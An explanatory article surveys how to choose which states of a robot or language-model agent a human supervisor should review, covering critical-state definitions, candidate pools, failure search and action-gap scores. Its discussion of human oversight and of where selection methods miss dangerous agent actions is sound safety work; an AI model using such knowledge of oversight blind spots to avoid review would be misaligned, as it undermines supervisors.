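# Choosing Which States to Show a Human in Sequential Decision-Making

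## Why it matters which states a person is asked about

Many machines act in steps: a robot crossing a building, a driving program in a simulator, a language model that edits a code repository one command at a time. People supervise these agents partly by answering questions about them, such as which action would have been right in a given situation, or whether a proposed action is safe. An agent passes through far more situations than anyone has time to review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use language-model agents, covers millions of interactions. A person or an algorithm therefore has to choose the few situations that a reviewer will see. Researchers in imitation learning, robotics and statistics have all worked on that choice, often under different names.

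Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels around an office building. It takes 10,000 steps in a working day, almost all of them in corridors where moving slightly left or right makes no difference. Ten steps take it past a glass vase on a low stand. Its designers rewarded short routes but included no penalty for hitting the vase. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses the same kind of accident to show what can happen when a reward function leaves something out. If the robot's supervisor has time to answer 100 questions, which 100 steps should they be about?

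### The vocabulary

The *state* is everything about the robot's situation at one step that affects what happens next, such as its position, its speed, and whether the vase is within reach. An *action* is what the robot does in that state, such as turning or stopping. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and running it produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions. For a language-model agent, *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) counts the whole interaction history as part of the state, because the model picks its next command based on that history.

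The value of an action, or *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s. This total depends on how the agent acts afterwards, and papers make different assumptions about that. Pernot and Retault assume the agent continues with its current policy, while Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, assume it takes the best action at every later step. In an empty corridor, the Q-values of a step to the left and a step to the right are nearly equal. Beside the vase, the step that clips the stand has a much lower Q-value than the others if the reward penalizes broken glass. This robot's reward doesn't, so the Q-values it computes are nearly equal beside the vase too.

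A policy's *state distribution* is how often each state occurs when the policy runs. To draw a state from it, one runs the policy and picks a random step from the trajectory. States beside the vase make up one in a thousand steps under the present policy, and would make up none under a policy that took the back stairs.

A *query* is one question put to a person about one state. *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) lists other kinds of question, including choices between two whole trajectories and requests for a demonstration from a given starting point. The *budget* is the number of queries, or the total human effort, that the supervisor can spend. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent decides whether to ask at each step t by setting q_t to 1 or 0, and it sees the mentor's action only if q_t = 1. With a budget of 100 queries,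 the q_t can add up to at most 100.

### How this differs from labelling pictures

Choosing which examples a person should label is an old problem in supervised learning, called active learning. Because labels cost money, an algorithm might select from a million stored photographs the ones whose labels would help most. Labeling the photographs doesn't change them, but a supervisor's answer can change which states an agent visits. If the answer changes a robot's policy so that it takes another route, it will reach different states, and some of the states in last week's log may never come up again.

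Suppose a policy learned from an expert's runs picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) states that in the worst case, the expected number of mistakes over T steps grows as T²ε rather than Tε. This is because the first mistake can carry the agent into states unlike any in its training data, where it makes more mistakes. With ε = 0.001 and runs of 100 steps, the worst case is about ten mistakes per run instead of one in every ten runs.

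In many tasks, mistakes do less harm than in the worst case. Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for a policy that does well on the states it reaches by itself, and that bound depends on how much harm one wrong action does if the expert takes over immediately. The expert can recover from a wrong turn with a delay of a few seconds, but cannot undo a collision with the vase.

Candidate states are also hard to obtain. An active learner that classifies photographs starts with a collection of them, but Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, point out that an imitation learner has no equivalent. It should learn about the states the expert would visit, but it can discover them only by asking the expert what to do at every step, which uses up its limited queries. If it treats all conceivable states as equally likely, it will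 ask about states that hardly ever occur. In their example, a bicycle is already falling and no action can prevent the crash. Standard active learning tends to ask about such states, even though the answer is useless and a human expert would notice the waste.

One error can also end a run. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), the agent's control stops when it enters an error state, and the risk of a state is the probability that a run from there, under a given policy, ends in an error state. If the delivery robot's run stops at the vase, the log has no record of the corridor beyond it. The runs that went wrong are therefore the ones missing their later steps.

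### Teaching, measuring, stopping

In much of the literature, the purpose of asking a person about states is to teach the learner. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which a querying strategy specifies the time steps at which the expert supplies the right action, and the learner then updates on the enlarged dataset. In this setting, an answer is useful if it improves the policy, so asking about a corridor that the robot already handles well wastes the expert's time, even if the corridor is typical.

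When the purpose is to measure, the policy stays fixed and the supervisor wants to know how often it goes wrong. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for ordinary predictive models, and at least two of its observations carry over to agents. First, testing a model on the cases where it is least certain, without correcting for that choice, makes it look worse than it is, because those cases tend to be harder than average. Second, a tester can't leave out states where the outcome is random, even though a teacher should skip them. If people step out of a lift unpredictably and a robot has to guess which way to swerve, no number of answers will make the lift predictable, but the robot's wrong guesses there are still part of its error rate.

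Another purpose of asking a person is to stop a harmful action before it takes effect. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017), a person sees the current state and the agent's proposed action at every step, and replaces any catastrophic action with a safe one. Unlike the other purposes, this one requires the answer to arrive before the action takes effect. A correct answer that arrives after the vase has fallen may still teach the robot something, but it can't prevent the fall. The environment also has to move slowly enough for a person to intervene.

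Saunders and colleagues distinguish catastrophes that a person can still prevent at the last moment from those that an earlier decision has made unavoidable. In the video game Pong, a player about to lose a point often made the decisive error hundreds of frames earlier. Their experiments use only the first kind of catastrophe, so their overseer needs no skill at the game. To prevent the second kind, the person would have to see a state much earlier than the one just before the harm and recognise the danger in it, which takes a far better understanding of the task.

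One answer can serve more than one purpose. Saunders and colleagues, for example, also use the human's interventions to train a program that takes over the watching. But the best state to ask about often depends on the purpose. Once the robot has learned to keep its distance from the vase, a teacher has little left to gain from the steps beside it. A tester still needs some of those steps to confirm that the robot keeps its distance, and an overseer needs to see one only if the robot is about to go wrong.

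### What "critical state" means

Writers on this subject often use "critical state" or a similar phrase, but not always with the same meaning. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) note in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* that definitions of criticality are ambiguous even within their own field.

Huang and colleagues call a state critical if it matters a great deal which action the robot takes. On an empty highway, a car can speed up slightly or drift a little to one side without consequence, but if the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car has to slow down at once. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the same idea as how much the expected return varies across the available actions. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) uses a worst-case version, which is how much a small disturbance to the action, chosen to do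 damage, could worsen the outcome.

Pernot and Retault's definition is stricter in considering only actions that the policy might take, but looser in counting a state as critical if those actions lead to even slightly different distributions of return. A coding agent is in a critical state when it decides whether a bug is in the parser or the optimizer. It is in a routine state when it has already decided to inspect the test failures and only has to choose between running the full suite and running the one failing test. If the policy always takes the same action in a state, that state is routine, however bad the untried alternatives are. Their purpose is to explain when training is inefficient, and for that the omission is harmless. But the definition would be a poor guide for a supervisor worried about what the agent might do after its next update.

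Anand and Saisubramanian use "critical states" differently, to mean states with a large *learning gap*, where the robot's model of side effects is far from what human feedback reveals. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a related idea, "critical decision points". These are states, not necessarily dangerous, where people with different goals would act differently, so a robot watching one person can infer that person's goal.

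In traffic research, "criticality" is closer in meaning to danger itself. Westhofen and colleagues understand it as the combined risk to everyone involved if the traffic situation continues, though braking may still help. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), however, describes danger that no action can avoid. Its "dead-ends" are patient states from which a bad outcome is certain under every possible treatment. The paper does not call these states critical, and by Huang and colleagues' definition they are the opposite, because the choice of action no longer matters.

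The delivery robot can be in any combination of these conditions:

| Situation | Does the choice of action matter much? | Would a person's answer differ from the model's prediction? | Is harm likely whatever the robot does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | no | no | no |
| Beside the vase, before anyone has mentioned vases | yes | yes | no |
| Beside the vase, after the robot has learned to avoid it | yes | no | no |
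| On a rubber mat that the model wrongly marks as fragile | no | yes | no |
| Vase already toppling | no | perhaps | yes |

From here on, a *critical state* is one in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome, as in Huang and colleagues' definition. "Outcome" means the real outcome, as the people affected would judge it, because an agent can estimate that its actions are about equally good even when the stakes are high, as this robot does beside the vase. Huang and colleagues use such discrepancies. If a car's policy does not treat a red light as critical, a person who looks through the states it does treat as critical may notice that red lights are missing and decline to ride.

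### The trade-off

A representative sample hardly ever contains the dangerous states. If the supervisor picks the 100 steps at random, the expected number beside the vase is 0.1, and about nine times in ten there will be none. The answers will give a fair picture of how the robot behaves in corridors, but usually no information about the vase. If the supervisor instead collects ten days of logs and asks only about the 100 steps beside the vase, the answers will show in detail what the robot does there. But an error in 30 of those steps doesn't mean that the robot errs 30% of the time, and the supervisor will have learned nothing about the other 99.9% of the robot's day, including how it handles doors and lifts.

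The rarer the important states are, the more likely a random sample is to miss them. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, report that automated vehicles as safe as human drivers would have one fatal accident per 100 million miles on average, so no feasible random sample of their driving would be large enough. Language-model agents may be an easier case. *CARL* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers resampled a search agent's actions in 294 states from 70 question-answering tasks and measured the effect on reward. The choice of action had almost no effect in more than half of the states and a large effect in about a tenth. A hundred questions about random states would therefore include about ten where the choice matters a lot. But a mistake in a search task only leads to a wrong answer, and actions that do serious harm could be much rarer than those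 that determine whether a task succeeds.

Liu and Feng show when ordinary states can be dropped altogether in teaching a policy. If ordinary events contribute nothing on average to the direction in which training moves the policy, leaving them out gives the same expected update with less noise. Liu and Feng add that it is hard to say which events belong in the rare set. Crashes alone are not enough, because the policy also has to learn from near misses that ended well, and even a trajectory that ends in a crash may contain long stretches in which nothing was yet at stake. Ordinary states cannot be dropped when measuring a policy, because small errors in them count towards the total and there are very many such states.

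Sampling dangerous states also requires someone to have recognised the danger. The robot's designers didn't think of vases, and a supervisor who asks only about known hazards is unlikely to find the next omission. Asking about random states can reveal it, but slowly. If a hazard occupies one step in a thousand, the supervisor would need about 700 random questions for an even chance of hitting it.

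## Gathering the states to choose from

Every selection rule picks from a pool of candidate states, so those 700 random questions can reveal the hazard only if the pool contains it. If the robot worked on another floor all week, its log contains no vase, and no way of picking steps from the log will produce one. The pool can come from an expert's runs, the learner's own runs, logs of actual use, a generative model that produces new states, or a deliberate search for failures, and each source leaves out different dangerous states.

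### Runs by the expert and runs by the learner

Suppose a person steers the delivery robot by remote control for a day. The record includes the ten steps past the vase, taken correctly. But a competent driver never scrapes the stand, so the record has no state in which the robot is touching it and has to back away. Expert runs include the dangers that the expert meets and handles, but not the states that only a worse driver would get into, where a learner's first mistake leads to the next.

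Ross and colleagues collect the missing states by running the learner's own policy. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on the expert's runs. The learner then runs that policy, the expert gives the right action for every state it visited, and the learner trains a new policy on the old and new answers together. The cycle repeats, and the algorithm returns the policy that does best on validation data. Early policies make many mistakes and reach states that no longer matter once the policy improves, so the algorithm lets the expert take some of the steps in the first few rounds. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest version, in which the expert takes steps only in the first round, often works best in practice.

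They also prove a guarantee. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a total expected cost over T steps of at most

(the expert's cost) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the average error rate of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T rather than T².

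Plain DAgger queries the expert about every state the learner visits, which means 10,000 questions for one day's run of the delivery robot. Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) object in *Active Imitation Learning* that so many questions make the method impractical with human experts. With a budget of 100 questions, it makes more sense to fill the pool with states from the learner's runs and use another rule to pick from it.

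The learner's pool contains the hazards its current policy runs into, including the states that follow its mistakes. It lacks hazards that the policy happens to avoid now but might meet after the next update. Outside a simulator, the only way to collect a state in which the robot is touching the stand is to let the robot touch it.

### Logs of actual use

Logs need no extra runs. If neither the policy nor the building has changed, each state also appears in them about as often as it will occur in future. They include any hazard that has already come up in ordinary work, along with what the agent did about it. But a log covers only the states the logged policy reached, and its gaps are hard to notice by reading it.

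Dukkipati, Ayyagari and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Offline Policy Improvement*, look for such gaps automatically. Given a set of logged runs, they choose where to start a limited number of new ones. They train several models to turn each state into a vector. If the models' vectors for a state are far apart, the log probably contains few similar states, so new runs start there and can stop once they reach states like those in the log. One test uses a simulated roundabout with four exits, where the log leaves out the exit the car has to take. Across simulated driving, maze and walking tasks, they report needing up to 75% less new interaction than competing methods.

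No person answers questions in these experiments, and the measure picks out unfamiliar states rather than dangerous ones. An empty storeroom that the robot has never entered could score as high as an unlit stairwell. The method also chooses among candidate starting points that the environment supplies, so it cannot add a situation that appears in neither the log nor the candidates.

A method can also combine logs with fresh runs. *A New Framework for Query Efficient Active Imitation Learning* (Hsu, 2019) draws some questions from the learner's current run and others from a store of its past experience. The evidence for this combination is limited to learning curves from a maze and a car-racing game.

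### Invented states

A generative model can produce states that no agent has visited. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use one in a method they call ReQueST. An agent first acts at random in the training environment, and its records train a model of which trajectories are likely. The method then searches for a trajectory τ that maximizes

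J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) estimates how useful it would be to have τ labelled, p(τ) is how likely the model considers τ, and λ sets how much realism counts. The user marks each step of the invented trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of neural networks learns to predict those marks, and the search begins again.

Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J:

- One favours trajectories on which the networks disagree.
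- Another favours trajectories that the networks rate highly, so that the user can correct them when they mistake bad behaviour for good.
- A version that favours low ratings adds examples of unsafe states, which ordinary runs seldom supply.
- The last favours trajectories unlike any that the user has already labelled.

In one of their experiments, an agent has to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. It starts in the lower left during training and rarely comes near the trap, but in the test it starts in the upper right. Methods that showed the human only real runs produced models that missed the trap, and their agents fell into it 75% of the time. ReQueST generated positions inside the trap and showed those to the human. The resulting model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

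The result shows that invented states can fill a gap in real ones, but Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that unrealistic queries would work best. In the car-racing game, where training and test conditions were alike, the best results came from allowing only trajectories that were possible under the model. Reddy and colleagues suggest that users would find strange images hard to interpret and label. Their users were programs that looked up the true reward, so the experiments don't measure how well people cope with such images.

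A generator is also limited by its training data. In another experiment, Reddy and colleagues wanted their method to generate handwritten digits from 0 to 4, though the training environment contained only 5 to 9, so they trained the generator on all ten digits. Similarly, a generator trained only on corridors may produce odd corridors but is unlikely to produce a vase. If an agent collects the training data by acting at random, it may also enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reply that one generator can serve many later tasks, or can be trained on safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

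### Searching for failures

When failures are very rare, even the learner's own runs may contain none. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand, using about 300,000 episodes. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a tester who picked starting positions at random would need more episodes than the training used.

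Their search uses training records of which starting positions led to falls, including those from early in training, when the agent was weaker and the humanoid fell much more often. A neural network learns from these records to predict the probability of failure from a given start. The search draws many starting positions from the usual distribution, runs the trained agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. For the median of five agents, it found a fall after about 33 episodes instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, it needed about 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

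These savings depend on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the final one, and Uesato and colleagues say the method is not enough if the failures look nothing alike. They also tried a simpler method, rerunning the starts that had caused failures during training. This often took much less testing than random sampling, but it can miss failures altogether because an agent may learn to handle those starts without becoming safe in general, as happened with one of the humanoid agents. A supervisor who fills the pool from a list of past incidents runs the same risk.

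A search designed to find one failure quickly can also produce a poor pool of states. Uesato and colleagues note that if the failure probabilities were known, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the single riskiest start. A reviewer would then see the same accident many times. Their method instead draws new candidate starts each time, mainly because the predicted probabilities may be wrong, and this also makes the failures more varied.

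Uesato and colleagues choose only how an episode starts, while adaptive stress testing also controls what happens to the agent along the way. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), a reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances at each step, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, and tries to find the most probable sequence that ends in failure. Probability matters because some failure is nearly always possible. No driver could avoid an oncoming car that swerves into their lane at the last moment, for example, so a tester learns little about the driver from finding that case. Lee and colleagues used the method to search for near-collisions between aircraft using prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system. Another version finds cases where a new system fails and an older one does not, which would suit a supervisor who has just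 updated a policy.

A search like this needs a measure of progress toward a failure, since most runs end without one. Its reward can include a heuristic that ranks the harmless runs, for example by how close the delivery robot came to the stand. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) combines stress testing with critical states that experts in the field identify. Changing the search algorithm can also help. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable than those found by the tree search used in the earlier aircraft work, and did so more efficiently.

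Failure search reaches rarer dangers than the other sources of candidates, but someone has to define failure before it starts. If the simulated building has no vase, or the definition of failure doesn't include breaking one, the search will never report a broken vase. Finding no failures also doesn't prove that the agent is safe, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, methods of this kind generally give up completeness so they can handle large systems.

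### The fallen bicycle

A pool can also include states that aren't worth asking about, like the earlier example of the bicycle that no action can save. In the journal version of their work on active imitation learning, Judah and colleagues simulate a rider who has to keep a bicycle upright for 1,000 time steps. A bicycle that falls stays down for the rest of the run. When they let an ordinary active learner choose from all conceivable states, nearly all its questions were about bicycles that had fallen or were certain to fall, because its uncertainty about those states made them look informative.

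Judah and colleagues turn the problem into a series of ordinary active-learning problems to get a pool closer to the states the expert would visit, without having to follow the expert step by step. In each round, their algorithm, RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning), runs the latest policy in a simulator and collects the states it visits, without asking the expert anything. An ordinary active learner then chooses which of those states to ask the expert about and trains the next policy on the answers.

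Even if the first policy is terrible, its states are worth asking about because it starts its runs in the same states as the expert. Asking about those starting states lets the learner get the first action nearly right, so the second state is also typical for the expert. In the next round, the learner can get the second action right, and so on. After t rounds, the learner and the expert mostly agree for the first t steps.

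In theory, RAIL can greatly reduce the number of questions. Let ε now be the total reward the learner may lose, compared with the expert, over a run of T steps. If ordinary active learning reaches its best-case efficiency, RAIL needs on the order of T log(T³/ε) answers, while learning from complete expert runs needs on the order of T³/ε. With T = 100 and ε = 1, ignoring constant factors, that is about a thousand answers rather than a million. If active learning gives no advantage, however, RAIL can need up to T times as many answers as learning from complete expert runs.

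The practical version, RAIL-DA, keeps the answers from all earlier rounds and asks only one question per round. It fills the pool by training five policies on different resamplings of the answers so far and running each of them in the simulator. Then it gives every state in the pool the score

committee disagreement × density,

where committee disagreement is how evenly the votes of several such policies are split over the right action, and density is how common similar states are in the pool. The learner asks about the state with the highest score. If only one of the five policies blunders into a state, late in a bad run, that state has a low density and seldom wins. This is *density weighting*.

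Judah and colleagues compared density weighting with choosing by committee disagreement alone and with choosing at random, using the same kind of pool for each. Density weighting did better than both in three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, balancing the bicycle, and controlling one unit in a battle in the strategy game Wargus. In a fourth task, driving on a busy five-lane highway, it beat random choice but tied with unweighted disagreement.

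The difference comes from how much the learner gains from answers about unusual states. In the first three tasks, it has little to gain from many states, such as those where the pole or bicycle has fallen or the enemy far outnumbers the friendly side. On the highway, asking whether to move left, move right or stay in lane gets a useful answer almost anywhere, including in states the expert seldom visits. Even choosing by disagreement from all possible states, without trying to match the expert's, did about as well as RAIL-DA there. Density weighting is useful when a mistake leads to a state the agent can't recover from.

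Another comparison varied how many questions the learner asked before it retrained and collected new states. On the bicycle, a learner that asked one question per round reached the expert's level after just over 50 questions. With 100 questions per round, performance fell at first. The early policies crash almost at once, so the first pool consists mostly of useless states. A learner that asks 100 questions per round wastes the first 100 on that pool, while one that asks a single question wastes only that one before its next policy collects a slightly better pool.

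Judah and colleagues say that learning from those early states did harm, but they don't explain exactly how. A likely reason is that the learner's policy was a simple linear model. The expert program had to name some action even when the bicycle could no longer be kept from falling, and fitting those arbitrary answers would have pulled the model away from the right actions for an upright bicycle.

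### Lost states and recoverable ones

Density weighting drops rare states, whether or not the agent can still recover from them. Good policies for riding a bicycle rarely reach states where it is about to hit the ground, or states where it is leaning badly but can still be saved. An expert's answer about a state where the bicycle can still be saved could prevent a crash.

The same thing happens in the office. Suppose the five policies are evenly split about what to do beside the vase, which counts as a disagreement of 1, and such states make up one in a thousand of the pool. Their score is 0.001. A doorway that makes up one state in fifty, with a disagreement of only 0.2, scores 0.004. The learner queries the doorway first because the score ignores how much harm a mistake would do. States where the vase is already toppling would also score 0.001 if they were equally rare and equally disputed,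 even though the human's answer matters enormously beside the vase and no longer matters once it is toppling.

Judah and colleagues measured average performance from ordinary starting points, so their experiments were not designed to reveal this drawback. An accident that happens once in several thousand runs would hardly change the average. ReQueST's λ log p(τ) term also penalizes improbable states. Adaptive stress testing prefers probable events too, but it considers only runs that end in failure, so it weighs a rare hazard against other hazards rather than against doorways.

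A supervisor with a simulator can tell the two kinds of state apart by attempting a rescue. Restart the simulation from the doubtful state, hand control to the best policy available or to a skilled person, and see whether harm follows. Then restart it, force one wrong action, and hand over control after that. Ross and colleagues' u is the largest difference that a single wrong action can make in this way, but the comparison can also be made for one state at a time:

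- In an empty corridor, the rescuer does well with or without the wrong action.
- Beside the vase, the rescuer does well if it takes over at once and badly after the wrong action.
- Once the vase is toppling, the rescuer does badly either way.

Only the toppling vase is a lost state, but one more wrong action changes nothing in the corridor either. To tell the two apart, the supervisor also has to look at how the rescue turns out.

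The outcome has to include the harm in question. This robot's reward has no penalty for broken glass, so comparing rewards would miss the difference. A failed rescue is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better rescuer might have succeeded. Discarding a recoverable state could also hide a preventable accident, which is worse than the one question that keeping a lost state may waste. It therefore makes sense to discard a state only after several different attempts have failed.

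A supervisor who has no simulator can ask the reviewer which states to discard. Judah and colleagues suggest letting the expert reject a question as bad when no action would help or the situation would never arise. In their earlier work, such replies influenced which questions came next, but they left using the replies to train the policy to future research. The reviewer's form should list the two grounds for rejection as separate options. Experts may never reach a state because it is hopeless or because they are careful, and a learner that does reach it needs help only in the second case.

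The supervisor can also use a lost state to find a more useful one. If a run ends with a broken vase, the supervisor can attempt rescues from earlier and earlier points until one succeeds. The last recoverable state is a good one to show a teacher because the agent still had a choice there. In a predictable simulator with a reliable rescuer, the supervisor can find this state in a 1,000-step run with about ten attempts by always trying the middle of the remaining stretch, which rules out half of it each time. If chance plays a part, each point tested needs several attempts.

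Whether to keep the lost states depends on how the human's answers will be used. Someone teaching the policy can leave them out. Someone measuring the policy has to count them, because a robot that reaches one has failed. An overseer who has to prevent harm gains nothing from seeing them and needs to see the last recoverable state while there is still time to act.

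## Scoring how much the choice of action matters

Once the delivery robot's supervisor has a pool of states, the next step is to rank them by how much depends on the robot's choice of action. The ranking usually starts from the agent's Q-values, because they already score every action in every state. An *action gap* uses those scores to measure how much better the best action in a state is than the alternatives. Researchers differ over which alternatives to compare it with, and the choice changes which states a reviewer sees.

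### Gaps and entropy

One measure compares the best action with the worst:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used this formula to decide when a trained program should advise a learner. In their method, *importance advising*, the teacher watches the student play and suggests an action whenever I(s) reaches a threshold, until its budget of advice runs out. They reason that if all the actions have the same Q-value, it doesn't matter which one the student takes. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used the same formula to show people how an agent behaves. Their algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps five clips around the states with the highest I(s). Each clip lasts 40 steps, so the viewer also sees what came before and after.

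Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average:

max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a),

where |A| is the number of actions. This is the expected cost of acting at random in that state instead of taking the best action. Spielberg and Azaria, in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, use the variance of the Q-values across actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the best Q-value minus the second best, a variant it takes from earlier work.

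Huang and colleagues also give a measure that needs no Q-values, the entropy of the policy:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action. With four actions it can reach ln 4, or about 1.39, when all four are equally likely. A state counts as critical if its entropy is *below* a threshold.

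A policy's entropy shows how much the choice of action matters only if the policy was trained the right way. Huang and colleagues trained their policies to maximize reward plus a bonus for entropy at each step. Such a policy acts randomly where randomness barely reduces reward and commits to an action where it would reduce reward a lot. An agent trained for reward alone may take the same action every time, even in an empty corridor, and then every state looks critical. Even with the bonus, Huang and colleagues found Q-values more reliable, because a policy can collect the bonus by exploiting quirks of the environment. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands at some limit, the policy can vary its commands beyond that limit without changing what the car does.

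### Four states in the office

Suppose the robot has four actions, its reward penalizes broken glass, and its Q-values are accurate. In the corridor (s1), one action is slightly better than the others. Beside the vase (s2), three actions are fine and one clips the stand. At a lift with closing doors (s3), one action gets the robot inside and the other three leave it waiting. In s4, the vase is already toppling. For the entropy column, the robot follows a softmax policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q.

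| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Variance | Best minus second best | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, corridor | 10, 9, 9, 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1 | 1.27 |
| s2, beside the vase | 10, 10, 10, −90 | 100 | 25 | 1,875 | 0 | 1.10 |
| s3, closing lift | 10, −10, −10, −10 | 20 | 15 | 75 | 20 | 0.00 |
| s4, vase toppling | −90, −90, −90, −90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

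An entropy threshold of 0.5 flags only the lift. It misses the vase because a policy that avoids the one terrible action still has three equally good ones to choose from, so the entropy is about ln 3, or 1.10. A 9,000-point penalty for breaking the vase would not change that. Raising the threshold to 1.2 would flag the vase, but also any state where one action is only 10 points worse than three equal others, because the entropy there is also about 1.10.

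The entropy figures also depend on the size of the training bonus. If the bonus were 20 times larger, so that the policy followed e^(Q/20), the vase would have the lowest entropy of the four states, at 1.11, and the lift's entropy would rise to 1.27. A threshold that suits one training run may therefore be wrong for another with a different bonus.

The difference in value between the best and second-best actions also misses the vase, because three actions tie for best and the difference is zero. Like entropy, this score picks out states with only one right action. That could help a teacher who wants to correct a precise manoeuvre, but the score doesn't measure how bad the wrong actions are.

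Every gap measure gives s4, where harm is already unavoidable, the same score of zero as a state in which all four actions are worth 10.

### When there are many actions

In the table, best minus average and best minus worst rank the states in the same order, but they can rank states differently when the agent has many actions. Huang and colleagues divided their car's steering into 200 possible actions. If 199 of those were worth 10 and one were worth −90, the average would be 9.5. Best minus worst would be 100, but best minus average would be only 0.5, less than the corridor scores in the table.

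But best minus worst flags too many states. Spielberg and Azaria give the example of a car on a straight, empty road, which seems harmless even though a driver who turned sharply could hit a wall. Best minus worst would mark nearly every point on that road as critical. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense where many actions are possible, because the agent will never consider the worst one. The problem is extreme for a coding agent. It can nearly always type a command that deletes the repository, so the gap between its best and worst commands would hardly change from step to step.

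Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it before computing the variance. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already proposed giving more weight to plausible actions. If the robot clips the stand once in 1,000 passes, the weighted variance beside the vase is about 10 instead of 1,875. If it stops clipping the stand, the variance falls to zero.

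But this mixes how bad a mistake would be with how likely it is. Like Pernot and Retault's definition of a critical state, it misses bad actions that the policy avoids now but might take after its next update. One compromise is to keep the gap to the worst action but leave out actions that no recent version of the policy has come close to taking.

### Steps of language-model agents

A language-model agent usually has no Q-values, so recent work estimates how much the choice matters by trying different actions. *CARL* does this in an experiment that resamples the action at a state. After each resampled action, the agent finishes the run without further randomness, and the state's score is the standard deviation of the final rewards. This score is close to Spielberg and Azaria's weighted version, but it uses measured outcomes instead of predicted ones.

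Running a task to the end many times for every state takes a lot of compute, so in training the method uses the entropy of the agent's next action instead. It treats *high* entropy as the sign of a critical state, the opposite of Huang and colleagues' rule. The two rules suit different agents. Huang and colleagues' training rewards a policy for acting randomly wherever that does no harm. A search agent is uncertain when several search terms look plausible, some of which may lead nowhere. In the *CARL* experiments, the states with a large effect on reward had clearly higher entropy. When the researchers chose which states to explore further at random rather than by entropy, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100, was 2.2 points lower.

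However, this definition of criticality has the same drawback as the weighted variance. With the softmax policy from the table, the standard deviation is 0.5 in the corridor and nearly zero in the other three states, because the policy almost never takes a bad action beside the vase or at the lift.

*CARL* also reports that the choice of action tends to matter more before a search or a page visit than before summarizing or answering, and more in the first few steps than later. A supervisor without the budget to resample could use these patterns as a rough guide, although the paper found that neither the type of action nor its position is enough to determine how much the choice matters.

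Other methods start from runs that have already failed. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) counts a step as critical if a different action there verifiably turns the failure into a success. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a language model to name the one step that caused the failure, preferring the earliest of several similar candidates. Both could give a reviewer a good place to start reading a failed run, but neither would find a near-mistake in a successful run, such as the agent almost deleting the wrong folder.

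Some papers on language-model agents use "critical" in a different sense. In *CRISP* (2026), a step is critical if it belongs to the smallest chain of evidence that supports the final answer. In *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), an action is critical if it probably lies on the direct path to a correct solution. An unnecessary command that wipes a disk is not critical under either definition, so a supervisor who used these labels to find dangerous steps would miss it.

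### Checking the score by simulation

Gap scores are only as accurate as the Q-values used to compute them, but a simulator can be used to check them. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) replace the agent's next n actions with random ones, let the agent take over again, and measure the average loss of reward, which they call the *true criticality*. When n is 1, this loss equals the best Q-value minus the average Q-value, provided the agent normally takes the best action and the Q-values are accurate. The four office states would then score 0.75, 25, 15 and 0 again.

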